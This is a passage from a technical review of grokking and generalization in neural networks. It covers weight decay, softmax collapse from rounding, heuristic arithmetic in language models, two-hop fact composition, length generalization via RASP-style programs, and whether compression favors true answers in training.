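They then multiplied the network's output by a constant, $\alpha$. A large $\alpha$ makes the output very sensitive to the weights, so the network fits its data before its features have changed, whereas with a small $\alpha$ the weights have to change more and the features change early. On the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, the delay grew with $\alpha$ and was barely visible at $\alpha = 0.15$. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had induced grokking on MNIST by starting from large weights, and Kumar and colleagues removed that delay too, without shrinking the initial weights. This suggests that large initial weights cause grokking because they make training lazy. *Position* (2025) accordingly treats grokking as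 the result of a poor starting point, and lists other remedies, such as scaling the inputs down or the targets up.

These experiments are better evidence about when a network finds the rule than about whether it does. The network ends up with a poor solution only when $\alpha$ is so large that the features hardly change. Kumar and colleagues give no formula for how much data or training the switch requires, and they say the effect of optimizers like Adam is still poorly understood.

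*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that grokking occurs in several simplified settings with large initial weights and small weight decay. It attributes grokking to implicit bias, a training method's tendency to favor some of the solutions that fit the data over others. Early in training, the bias favors solutions that overfit, and a different bias later corrects this. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise describes a fast phase that fits the data with nearly fixed features, then a slow drift among weight settings that all fit it.

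Kumar and colleagues predict that grokking can happen without weight decay if the network eventually leaves the lazy regime. Lyu and colleagues also allow for this, because gradient descent may still tend to widen the gap between the correct answer's score and those of wrong answers, or to move toward flatter regions of the loss, though the transition may then be less sharp. Neither account explains why so many networks trained without weight decay never generalize.

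### Rounding errors that stop learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace many of those failures to rounding. A classifier turns its scores $z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the correct answer $y$ the probability

$$\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Computers usually store these numbers with 24 binary digits. At that precision, adding anything smaller than about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ to 1 leaves exactly 1. Since $e^{-16}$ is about $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$, the wrong answers no longer affect the sum once the correct answer's score is more than about 16 above each of theirs. The computed probability is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and training on the example no longer raises the correct score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes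 this absorption error from underflow, a second kind of collapse in which a number becomes too small for the computer to store.

The scores grow this large because raising them keeps lowering the loss even after every training answer is right, as in Varma and colleagues' theory. In a network with $L$ layers and no bias terms, multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies every score by $c^L$. With three layers, increasing all weights by 10% raises the scores by 33% without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues found that after the network had fitted its data, the training updates pointed increasingly toward scaling up the existing weights, especially in the last layer.

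They tested the explanation by intervening on each part of it:

- More digits in the softmax postponed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further, while fewer digits brought the collapse forward.
- Artificially removing the training signal for correct answers stopped generalization in much the same way as the collapse did.
- Replacing the exponential with a function that grows only linearly made networks grok without weight decay, in a setting where they otherwise stayed at chance. Their parameter norm rose substantially as they did so.
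- Removing the part of each update that only rescales the weights eliminated the delay. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained this way reached perfect test accuracy within 400 steps.

This is some of the strongest evidence in the debate, because the network goes from failing to succeeding with the same data and layers. It also offers a different explanation for why weight decay usually helps. Weight decay pulls the weights back along the direction that inflates the scores, which keeps the calculation accurate and leaves room for more useful changes.

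Prieto and colleagues also represented each input number as a random string of 14 zeros and ones instead of giving it its own symbol. Training and test accuracy then rose together without regularization. The table of training answers is as long as before, but it is apparently harder for the network to memorize.

### Switching weight decay on and off

With standard softmax and a limited training budget, a little weight decay can determine whether a network generalizes. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31 for 15,000 passes through the data. Without weight decay, none of five runs generalized, and test accuracy ended at zero. With a weight decay of 0.0001, all five grokked, as did all fifteen runs at three higher settings up to 0.003. At 0.01, the networks couldn't fit the training set.

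Circuit efficiency and softmax collapse both predict this result. Distinguishing them requires networks trained without weight decay whose softmax doesn't collapse, and Prieto and colleagues' similar networks grokked under those conditions. Grokking therefore doesn't require weight decay in general, even where it does in practice. The training length of 15,000 passes also matters, since Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without weight decay.

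In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) removed weight decay from a two-layer transformer after it had grokked the task of tracking how deeply nested each position is in a string of parentheses. Test accuracy was 98.2% when training continued with the original weight decay and 97.3% when it continued without it. The way the network stored its answer changed much more. A linear readout of an internal layer explained 85% of the variation in nesting depth with weight decay. Removing weight decay raised this to 99%, while the parameter norm grew from 15.3 to 40.4. A small nonlinear readout recovered about 99% either way, so weight decay had made the information harder to recover linearly but had not destroyed it.

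Xu concludes that weight decay drives compression after grokking, not generalization. The experiment supports the claim about compression better than the claim about generalization. All 24 of Xu's runs with weight decay from the start grokked, and none of the 24 without it did. And once a network fits its training data, removing weight decay does little to push it away from the rule it has learned. Ungrokking, in which networks lost the rule, more directly tests which solution is favored.

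Continued weight decay doesn't always preserve the rule either. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained 20 networks for 20,000 passes at four strengths of weight decay, and four of the networks failed to keep their accuracy to the end. This shouldn't happen if weight decay favors the rule over every other solution, so something late in training can override that preference.

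Sager and colleagues also found training methods that never learned the rule despite weight decay. One, feedback alignment, sends error signals backward through fixed random connections instead of through the network's own weights. Another uses only the sign of each component of the gradient. Both fitted the training set, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 passes, while ordinary training with the same data, network and weight decay grokked.

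Weight decay is part of their explanation. Once a network fits its training data, its weights can change in many directions without affecting its answers on that data. The loss gradient has no component in those directions, so weight decay can shrink the weights there unopposed. A training signal that isn't a true gradient may keep changing the weights in those directions and prevent them from shrinking. The norm of the weights in these directions began at about 30 and ended between 5 and 9 with the methods that grokked, and between 26 and 135 with those that memorized.

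They checked this by adding a fixed disturbance to ordinary training. When the updates were only weakly aligned with the gradient (a cosine of 0.4), test accuracy stayed at zero. As the disturbance shrank and the cosine rose to 0.95, final test accuracy climbed to 98%. This is good evidence that shrinking unneeded weights helps these networks generalize. It is also good evidence for the dynamical view, because the more efficient solution was available throughout and some training methods didn't reach it.

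### Whether optimizers compress without a penalty

Someone who favors compression can reply, as Varma and colleagues suspect, that gradient descent favors efficient circuits even without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof by Lyu and Li that applies to networks in which scaling the weights by $c$ scales the scores by $c^L$. After such a network has fitted its data, gradient descent tends to increase the normalized margin

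$$\min_i \frac{m_i(\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

where $m_i$ is the lead of the correct score over the best wrong one on example $i$. Making all the weights larger doesn't affect this ratio. To raise it, the network has to produce a larger lead from the same parameter norm, which is almost what Varma and colleagues mean by an efficient circuit.

A rising norm therefore doesn't refute circuit efficiency, because the scores may be rising faster. The rounding experiments fit this reading quite well, since softmax collapse would interrupt the slow improvement in the ratio of scores to norm, and reducing rounding error would let it continue.

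The method that removes rescaling fits too. For plain gradient descent, it replaces the gradient $g$ with

$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta \cdot g}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta,$$

which is perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras, a perpendicular step can never shorten the weight vector, so these networks can't be generalizing because their norm falls. But small steps barely lengthen it either. With the norm nearly fixed, the main way to lower the loss is to get better scores from the same norm. Sager and colleagues' experiments with Nero, an optimizer that holds the norm of each neuron's incoming weights fixed, are similar: the networks grokked without any weight decay.

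The reply works less well for Kumar and colleagues' examples. They used squared error, which gives each output a fixed target, so making the outputs ever larger does not keep lowering the loss. If the outputs are already near their targets while the weight norm continues to rise, the network is using larger weights to produce about the same outputs. That looks like falling efficiency, even as the network generalizes better. Some other measure of complexity might be falling, but defenders of the reply would need to name it in advance. Otherwise, they could apply the term "implicit compression" to any solution the optimizer reaches.

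### One rule in circuits of different sizes

Even when a network finds the rule, the training method affects how compactly it stores it. Sager and colleagues' main result is that the same cosine-based method for modular addition can occupy about 154 of a layer's 256 neurons, or about 254. They measured this from $a_j$, the norm of the weights leading out of neuron $j$. The effective number of neurons is

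$$\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

which is 256 if all the norms are equal and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight.

Ordinary training with Adam concentrated the rule in some of the layer's neurons. In this setup, the training program adds weight decay to the gradient before Adam rescales the total. A neuron with a small gradient still gets a full-sized update, but the update is mostly decay, so the neuron fades. About 84 neurons ended up nearly unused. When the researchers gave every neuron's gradient the same size without changing its direction, none faded and the rule spread across the layer.

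Two further changes confirmed the mechanism. Adjusting only each neuron's decay also spread the rule across about 254 neurons. Equalizing the gradients while keeping each neuron's original ratio of gradient to decay left the rule concentrated in about 147 neurons.

| | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Parameter norm | 26.1 | 26.7 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
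| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Training passes needed to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |

The spread-out network copes better with damage because no single neuron matters much. The concentrated one is easier to prune and adapts faster to subtraction, which takes 1,410 passes to learn from scratch. The nearly unused neurons account for about two thirds of that speedup, since they are available for the new task. Neither network helps with multiplication, which networks learn faster from scratch.

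The parameter norms of the two networks in the table differ by only about 2%, although a description of the concentrated network could leave out a large share of its neurons. An L2 penalty on the whole network therefore barely distinguishes the two. The compact circuit comes from the way weight decay interacts with Adam, neuron by neuron, so it isn't evidence that training found the shortest description of the rule.

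The claim that the two networks use the same algorithm needs a small qualification. For both networks, a fitted cosine formula gives the correct answer on every unseen pair, but it explains only 57% of the variation in the concentrated network's scores and 42% in the spread-out network's. The spread-out network also uses more frequencies.

Compression and generalization happened together, which counts against the idea that compression only simplifies the solution afterwards, although it doesn't show that one caused the other. When the network first fitted its training data, within 100 passes, all the neurons had nearly equal outgoing weights. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, after 1,250 to 1,500 passes, the circuit had already shrunk to roughly its final size. The spread-out networks learned the rule without shrinking in this way, and a network that had already grokked could switch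 to the spread-out form within 300 passes while keeping its test accuracy above 98%.

### Predicting when a network will grok

If dynamics decide, it should be possible to predict the delay from the training settings. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, set up 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers, of which 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. The best simple fit for the time to generalization was

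$$T \propto D^{-2.04}\,\lambda^{-0.64}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,H^{-0.27},$$

where $D$ is the fraction of the data used for training, $\lambda$ is weight decay, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is the network's width. Doubling the data makes grokking about four times as fast, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times as fast. The formula leaves 27% of the variance unexplained, and the fit excludes the runs that never grokked.

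In all 14 runs that Kataria followed closely, the parameter norm was lower at generalization than at memorization, with a median ratio of 0.42. If steady shrinkage alone determined the timing, reaching that ratio would take about $0.87/(\eta\lambda)$, and doubling either the learning rate $\eta$ or the weight decay $\lambda$ would halve that time. In the fit, doubling the learning rate speeds up grokking by a factor of only 1.4, and doubling the weight decay by a factor of only 1.6. The gradient presumably determines much of the timing too.

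The minimum weight decay for grokking varies widely between studies. Kataria puts the boundary at about 1.0 and conjectures that below it, generalization is suppressed no matter how long training lasts, though many of Kataria's own runs at 0.1 grokked. Verma estimates a threshold of 0.016 for small transformers and 0.051 for a simpler network more like Kataria's. These thresholds depend on how long the researcher waits. At 0.016 and Verma's learning rate, a weight that receives no gradient takes about 43,000 steps to halve. Above the threshold, Verma found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the time to grok from 1,090 passes to 83, but at 10 the networks collapsed.

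*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) also found failures on both sides. One network grokked fastest at a weight decay of 0.001 and couldn't fit its training data at 0.002. The paper reports that four-layer networks fail to grok, but this seems to result from the settings. The five failed runs used a weight decay of 0.002 and a width of 256. With twice the width, a quarter of the weight decay and a higher learning rate, four-layer networks grokked in all five runs.

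Manir and Rupa suggest that networks of a given width generalize once their weights shrink to a certain size. Two of their networks, which differed only in activation function, grokked at average weight sizes of 0.022 and 0.024, although one took 180,000 steps after memorizing and the other 54,000. But these results come from single runs, and Prieto and colleagues' networks grokked while their weight norms were rising. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear.

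Song and Ye (2026) make the most direct attempt to predict grokking as a race between memorization and generalization, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They measured how long transformers of many sizes take to memorize random labels and how long they take to generalize on modular division. Small models generalized without any delay, even when they had ample capacity to store the training answers, because they took longer to memorize than to generalize. Larger models memorize faster, and grokking should begin at the size where the two times cross.

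The predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988 across ten primes, but grokking began in models about 32% smaller than predicted. Song and Ye then extrapolated to larger primes, which come with larger datasets. They predicted that for primes above about 168, no model of any size would show a delay in all ten of its runs. They found five exceptions across the primes 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The prediction error also varies with the training settings, so each new setup needs its own calibration.

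This race predicts whether a network memorizes before learning the rule, but networks that generalize at once and networks that grok both end up with the rule. Showing that dynamics decide the final solution requires cases where the starting point or the training method changes what the network computes even after long training. Softmax collapse and feedback alignment come closest, since in both the network stays stuck on its memorized answers.

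## What networks learn between a lookup table and an exact rule

Varma and colleagues' theory works best when a network must either store answers or compute them, as in modular addition. On most tasks, a network can also combine many partial rules, each of which narrows down the answer. Such a combination may be more compact than the exact rule and may even fit the training data better.

### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

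In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama3-8B and three other language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. All the numbers were between 0 and 1,000, and Llama3-8B reads and writes each one as a single symbol.

To find which components of the model matter, the researchers replaced a component's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The components they found account for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough for each of the four operations.

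Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one fires on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of even numbers and a third raises those of numbers ending in 8. For 226 − 68, the first leaves 31 candidates, the second cuts them to 16, and the third leaves only 158, 168 and 178. One more pattern, such as the remainder after division by 7, would single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of simple patterns a bag of heuristics. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% fitted at least one of the patterns they defined.

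Switching neurons off confirmed that the model uses them. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95%. The problems the model got wrong matched slightly more heuristics on average than the ones it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. But the neurons added less to the correct answer's score on the problems it got wrong, partly because a neuron may fail to fire on some inputs that fit its pattern.

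A solution can add up partial evidence and still be exact. Nanda and colleagues' network adds up cosines that are each too weak alone, but it is exact because each cosine follows the same formula on every input. Llama's neurons also add up partial evidence, but they cover their patterns unevenly, so the total isn't guaranteed to be right.

Nikankin and colleagues point out that people chose the categories of heuristic, and that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) cautions that its methods can't rule out exact computation, which may coexist with heuristics in one model. The way these models behave is another reason to doubt that they learned a general rule for addition. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites findings that models good at ordinary addition did poorly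 with unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers when the order of the two numbers changed. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a set of components that handles simple arithmetic prompts but fails on word problems and code.

### How heuristics can beat the rule

Suppose 20 heuristics take 30 bits each to describe and together leave 0.01 excess bits per example, while the exact procedure takes 1,500 bits and leaves none. The heuristics then give the shorter total description for datasets of fewer than 90,000 examples.

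If the data don't follow the exact rule perfectly, the rule may never compress them better than the heuristics do. People round numbers, and they make some mistakes more often than others. If these habits leave the rule with 0.02 excess bits per example, and the heuristics capture enough of them to have only 0.01, then the heuristics have both the shorter description and the lower training loss. More data will not make the rule alone the better compression, although the rule plus a few heuristics for the deviations might eventually be better.

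Gradient descent gives heuristics a further advantage, because a single heuristic can lower the loss as soon as it appears, whereas half of a carrying procedure may be useless. Nikankin and colleagues tracked the heuristics in Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. The heuristics built up gradually, and those that survived to the end already supplied an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at earlier checkpoints. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so they saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. The model also didn't switch to an exact rule late in training, as networks do in grokking.

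### Facts that a network can't combine

A network can also learn a rule that is exact but applies to only some of what it knows. A language model may know that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, yet fail to complete "Barack's wife was born in" unless it writes out the middle step. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied an artificial version of this task with transformers trained from scratch.

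Their dataset had 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. The network trained on every fact, and on 273,600 two-step questions that combined facts from 95% of the dataset. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts. The network fitted its training data within about 14,000 training steps, but at that point it could answer at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the 95%. After roughly 50 times as many training steps, it answered nearly all of them. Its accuracy on questions that combined facts from the other 5% was still zero after two million training steps.

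The explanation lies in where the network stores its facts. The lower layers look up the first fact (Barack's wife is Michelle), and the upper layers look up the second (Michelle was born in 1964). Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact they use. Wang and colleagues compare solutions by the number of facts each must store, which for this dataset works out roughly as follows:

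| Solution | Facts stored | Two-step questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize every training question | 313,600 | Training questions only |
| Two copies, without the held-out facts in the upper layers | 78,000 | Those whose second fact is in the 95% |
| Two complete copies | 80,000 | All |
| One copy, used for both steps | 40,000 | All |

All four solutions fit the training data. The second needs the least storage of those available to an ordinary transformer, because completing the rule would mean storing 2,000 more facts without improving any training answer. Compression therefore explains why the network stopped memorizing and why it never learned the full rule. More data of the same kind wouldn't lead it to learn the full rule either.

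Wang and colleagues also found that the speed of generalization depended on the number of two-step questions per fact, and hardly at all on dataset size when that ratio stayed the same. In modular addition the rule has a fixed size, but here the general solution must also store every new fact. The general solution and the memorized one both grow in proportion to the dataset, so there is no fixed number of examples at which the general one becomes shorter.

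The same kind of network did learn to compare held-out facts, for example to decide which of two people is older. This task also needs two facts, but the network can look up both in the same layers. It needs to store each fact only once, so the solution that fits the training questions also works for the held-out facts.

### Sharing weights between steps

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the storage explanation by separating the two steps. Their transformer eventually answered many questions correctly when only the first fact was held out, but it failed whenever the second was held out. Training only the upper layers on the held-out facts, in the form the lower layers use to pass information upward, substantially improved performance on the failing questions.

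A looped transformer can store the exact rule more compactly, because it reuses its layers and one copy of the facts can serve both steps. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained four-layer networks on a dataset like Wang and colleagues'. Networks that applied their layers once failed completely on held-out combinations. Those that applied them twice learned to answer these combinations after about 7,000 passes through the data, and those that applied them four times after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as four layers applied twice, never answered any correctly. Because the facts and the task stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the architecture determined which solution was more compact.

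Looping doesn't guarantee that a network learns the full rule, though. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped transformer remained far from perfect, especially on held-out facts. That experiment had only two training questions for each fact that appeared in them, compared with 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' main run. This lower ratio may partly explain the difference.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, taught 2,000 new facts to networks with shared weights that had already learned to combine held-out facts. The networks could immediately use a new fact in the first step of a question. When the second step required a new fact, they found the right intermediate entity but needed much more training to give the answer. Even these networks had apparently learned to combine particular facts instead of learning a procedure that works for any fact they store.

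### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the two-step task, the researchers knew which facts the network had never combined. But it's harder to tell whether a network has learned a rule when it predicts almost perfectly. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion symbols in all. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new systems.

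Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. If the network had organized its predictions around this law, it should have needed little further training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it that training and then searched for the formula that best matched its predicted forces. They did this for five sets of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they got the correct law every time.

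They also tested networks trained on the board game Othello. Their method, an inductive bias probe, fine-tunes a network on many small invented tasks whose answers depend only on the state of the board. A network that represents the board should give the same answer to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The trained transformer did so 70% of the time, and the same network without Othello training did so 71% of the time. The trained network told different positions apart 62% of the time, compared with 84% for the one without Othello training.

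The Othello networks seemed to group positions that allow the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that still had the right legal moves. The original task was only to predict moves, so including board details that don't affect the next move would lengthen the description without lowering the loss.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbors, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead represented coordinates as ordinary numbers, using a simpler dataset in which one planet orbits a fixed sun. They also added noise to the past positions during training so that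 small errors wouldn't accumulate.

What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, its internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two, the pattern reversed, and the force reached about 0.999. Newton's law explains why two positions can be enough. If $\vec r_i$ is the position at step $i$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, the next position is approximately

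$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,\vec r_i}{\|\vec r_i\|^3}.$$

The last term is the effect of gravity, where $GM$ sets the strength of the sun's pull. A network given only two positions has to compute something like this term.

Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions gave lower prediction errors. If each position contains a random error of size $\sigma$, the first two terms of the formula amplify it to about $2.2\sigma$, whereas fitting an ellipse averages out the errors over the whole path. Training loss therefore favors the ellipse over the law that generated the data.

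A single planet orbiting a fixed sun moves in an ellipse, so the ellipse is an exact rule for the training task. It stops working if a second planet is heavy enough to pull the first off course. A rule can therefore be exact for a task without being the process that produced the data, and the task doesn't penalize a network for learning the rule instead of the process.

### What counts as short for a transformer

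These cases all suggest that how complex a rule is depends on the network that carries it out. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) makes this idea precise for length generalization, which means handling inputs longer than any in training. It conjectures that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs when a short program in the language RASP-L solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data.

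RASP-L allows roughly the operations that a transformer's layers can do easily. A program can apply a function to every symbol, or, for each position, select earlier positions that pass a test and combine their values. It can't use loops, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It can compare positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on them, such as finding the middle of the input.

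Copying shows how this differs from ordinary simplicity, because two versions of the task that look the same to a person need different programs. If no symbol repeats, a short program finds the last place where the current symbol appeared and copies the symbol after it. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols copied sequences of 50 perfectly. If the input contains only two symbols in random order, that program no longer works, because the current symbol has appeared in many places. The network would have to keep an exact count of positions, and Zhou and colleagues found that it failed on longer sequences.

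They also used the conjecture to make hard tasks easier. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last, so they had the network write the answer backward and added markers to show which digits belong together. Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, including those with the longest possible carries. For parity, they let the network write down the running result after each 1 in the string. This replaced a long loop with many short steps and helped the network handle longer inputs.

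Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L to contain programs that transformers can learn, so the argument may be circular. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) reduced this concern in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* by using C-RASP, a fully defined language in which one can prove that no program exists for a task. Its programs mainly count symbols and compare the counts. They found programs for 13 of 17 simple formal languages and proved that none exist for the other four. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols handled strings of 101 to 150 in the 13 languages but failed in the other four. LSTMs do well on all 17, including parity, which has no C-RASP program but requires an LSTM to remember only one bit.

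Huang and colleagues also proved that an idealized learner will generalize to longer inputs if the task has a program of this kind. The learner fits all inputs up to half its maximum length while minimizing a complexity penalty. Once that maximum is large enough, the learner is correct on all inputs up to the full maximum length. The penalty includes the sizes of various weights, the number of layers and the numerical precision, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary weight decay. It also gives no bound on how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) later proved that no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP programs in general.

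*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that, for two restricted versions of C-RASP, the number of examples needed is at most exponential in the length of the shortest program. The paper compares two tasks that would each take one line in Python. The first is to check whether a string has more than $k$ a's, and the second is to check whether the number of a's is even and no more than $2k$. In C-RASP, the program for the first task needs one comparison, and its length grows only with the number of digits in $k$. The program for the second has to list every allowed count (0, 2, 4 and so on), so it needs 51 comparisons when $k = 50$.

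The bound therefore grows only polynomially with $k$ for the first task but exponentially for the second. In experiments, transformers generalized almost perfectly on the first and failed on the second at moderate values of $k$. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm that the second task needs exponentially many examples, because the bound is only an upper limit on the number needed.

The results suggest that, for transformers on these tasks, compression favors the true rule when that rule is short in something like C-RASP. A rule's length in Python is a poor guide to whether compression will favor it. Changing the architecture changes which rules compression favors. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better results on copying, parity and addition from networks that repeat their layers more often for longer inputs.

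### Tests for telling a rule from an approximation

High accuracy on ordinary test data can't show that a network has learned an exact rule. Five kinds of test are more informative, but each can give the wrong impression.

**Trying every input** shows whether the network is right on the whole task, and it is possible for the 12,769 pairs in addition modulo 113. It can't show whether the network's method would work beyond that range. It is also impossible for most tasks. For example, there are about $10^{40}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a network that makes no mistakes on 10,000 random pairs could still be wrong on about 0.03% of them all, or $3 \times 10^{36}$ pairs.

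**Testing on longer inputs.** A lookup table fails on inputs longer than those it stores, but an approximation may pass if the longer inputs are easy. Zhou and colleagues' transformers could add longer random numbers in the usual digit order once they had the markers, but they failed when a carry had to pass through every digit. Random numbers almost never require this, because a carry passes through a given position only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. The test can also fail a network that has learned the rule, simply because the network never trained on the later positions in its input. Zhou and colleagues shifted their training examples to different positions for this reason.

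**Recombining familiar parts.** The result of a recombination test depends on which facts are held out. If Zhang and colleagues had held out only first facts, they would have missed their network's main failure. A network can also pass the test without finding the intermediate entity. Some networks trained by He and colleagues did this after receiving extra training questions that used the held-out facts as second steps. Their accuracy on new combinations rose with the late jump typical of grokking, but they then failed to combine newly taught facts with old ones.

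**Inspecting the mechanism** gave the best evidence for a rule in modular addition, because the researchers could write down the formula and show that removing its parts ruined performance. Finding a quantity inside a network is weaker evidence of a rule. For example, the orbit network with 100 past positions encoded the force fairly well but apparently relied on ellipses. Researchers also tend to find the kinds of structure they look for. Even when a network contains an exact rule, other parts of the network may overwhelm the rule's output, as Liu and Lu found when they trained networks on wrong answers.

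Vafa and colleagues' force test measured how well a network transferred to a related task, so it could detect a problem that didn't show up in the network's nearly perfect predictions. But a network might fail such a test because the extra training went badly, or because it had learned a different rule that is just as exact for the original task. For example, a network that fits ellipses perfectly won't necessarily be good at predicting forces.

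## Whether compression favors truth in language models

Most experiments so far trained small networks on many passes over clean data from a single task. A language model learns from text by a great many people, some of whom are wrong, and it sees most of that text about once. Researchers disagree about whether the findings from small networks carry over to language models. One version of the question is whether a model trained on both true and false answers will favor the true ones because they are easier to compress.

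### Predicting text is compressing it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a single character). Arithmetic coding can use these probabilities to compress a text into a file at most a bit or two longer than the model's total loss on that text, measured in bits, so better predictions produce a shorter file. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to measure how many bits of a text a model has stored. If each text appears only once in training, the model predicts it before learning from it, so the total loss over the run is the length of a prequential code for the entire corpus.

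Compression doesn't necessarily favor true rules over false ones. Suppose brackets are expanded correctly in some texts, as $a(b+c) = ab + ac$, and always as $ab + c$ in others. The wrong rule is about as short as the right one, and a model that has learned it can predict the wrong answers exactly. Unsystematic errors take more bits. If each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of twelve, the model needs about 3.6 bits to encode it, however many it has already seen.

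Even this extra code length doesn't make an ideal compressor favor the truth. Suppose half the texts give the correct answer, and nothing earlier in a text indicates whether it will. The shortest code then assigns the correct answer a probability of one half, whether the errors are systematic or random. Raising that probability to 59% would make the code slightly longer, because encoding whether an answer is correct would take an average of 1.024 bits instead of 1. A real network might still favor the truth if it learned the true rule faster or more completely than it learned the errors.

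### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch to test whether compression favors truth. The main corpus had 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, so $6x + 15 - 4x$ might come out as $2x + 11$ instead of $2x + 15$. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

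For every problem, Krestnikov listed all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced, 12 on average, and calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

$$\frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_k}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the model's probability for the correct solution, and $p_1$ to $p_k$ are its probabilities for the $k$ wrong ones. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%, no matter how many wrong solutions are possible. The table also gives two pairwise measures, which compare the correct solution only with the wrong one in the corpus.

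| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error used | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution wins | Consistent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

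When the errors were random, only the largest of these models assigned more than half of the probability to the correct solution. In a second corpus, each text solved its problem either correctly or incorrectly. On that corpus, a model of the same size assigned 59.4% of the probability to the correct solution, and a model with 12 million parameters already assigned it more than 50%.

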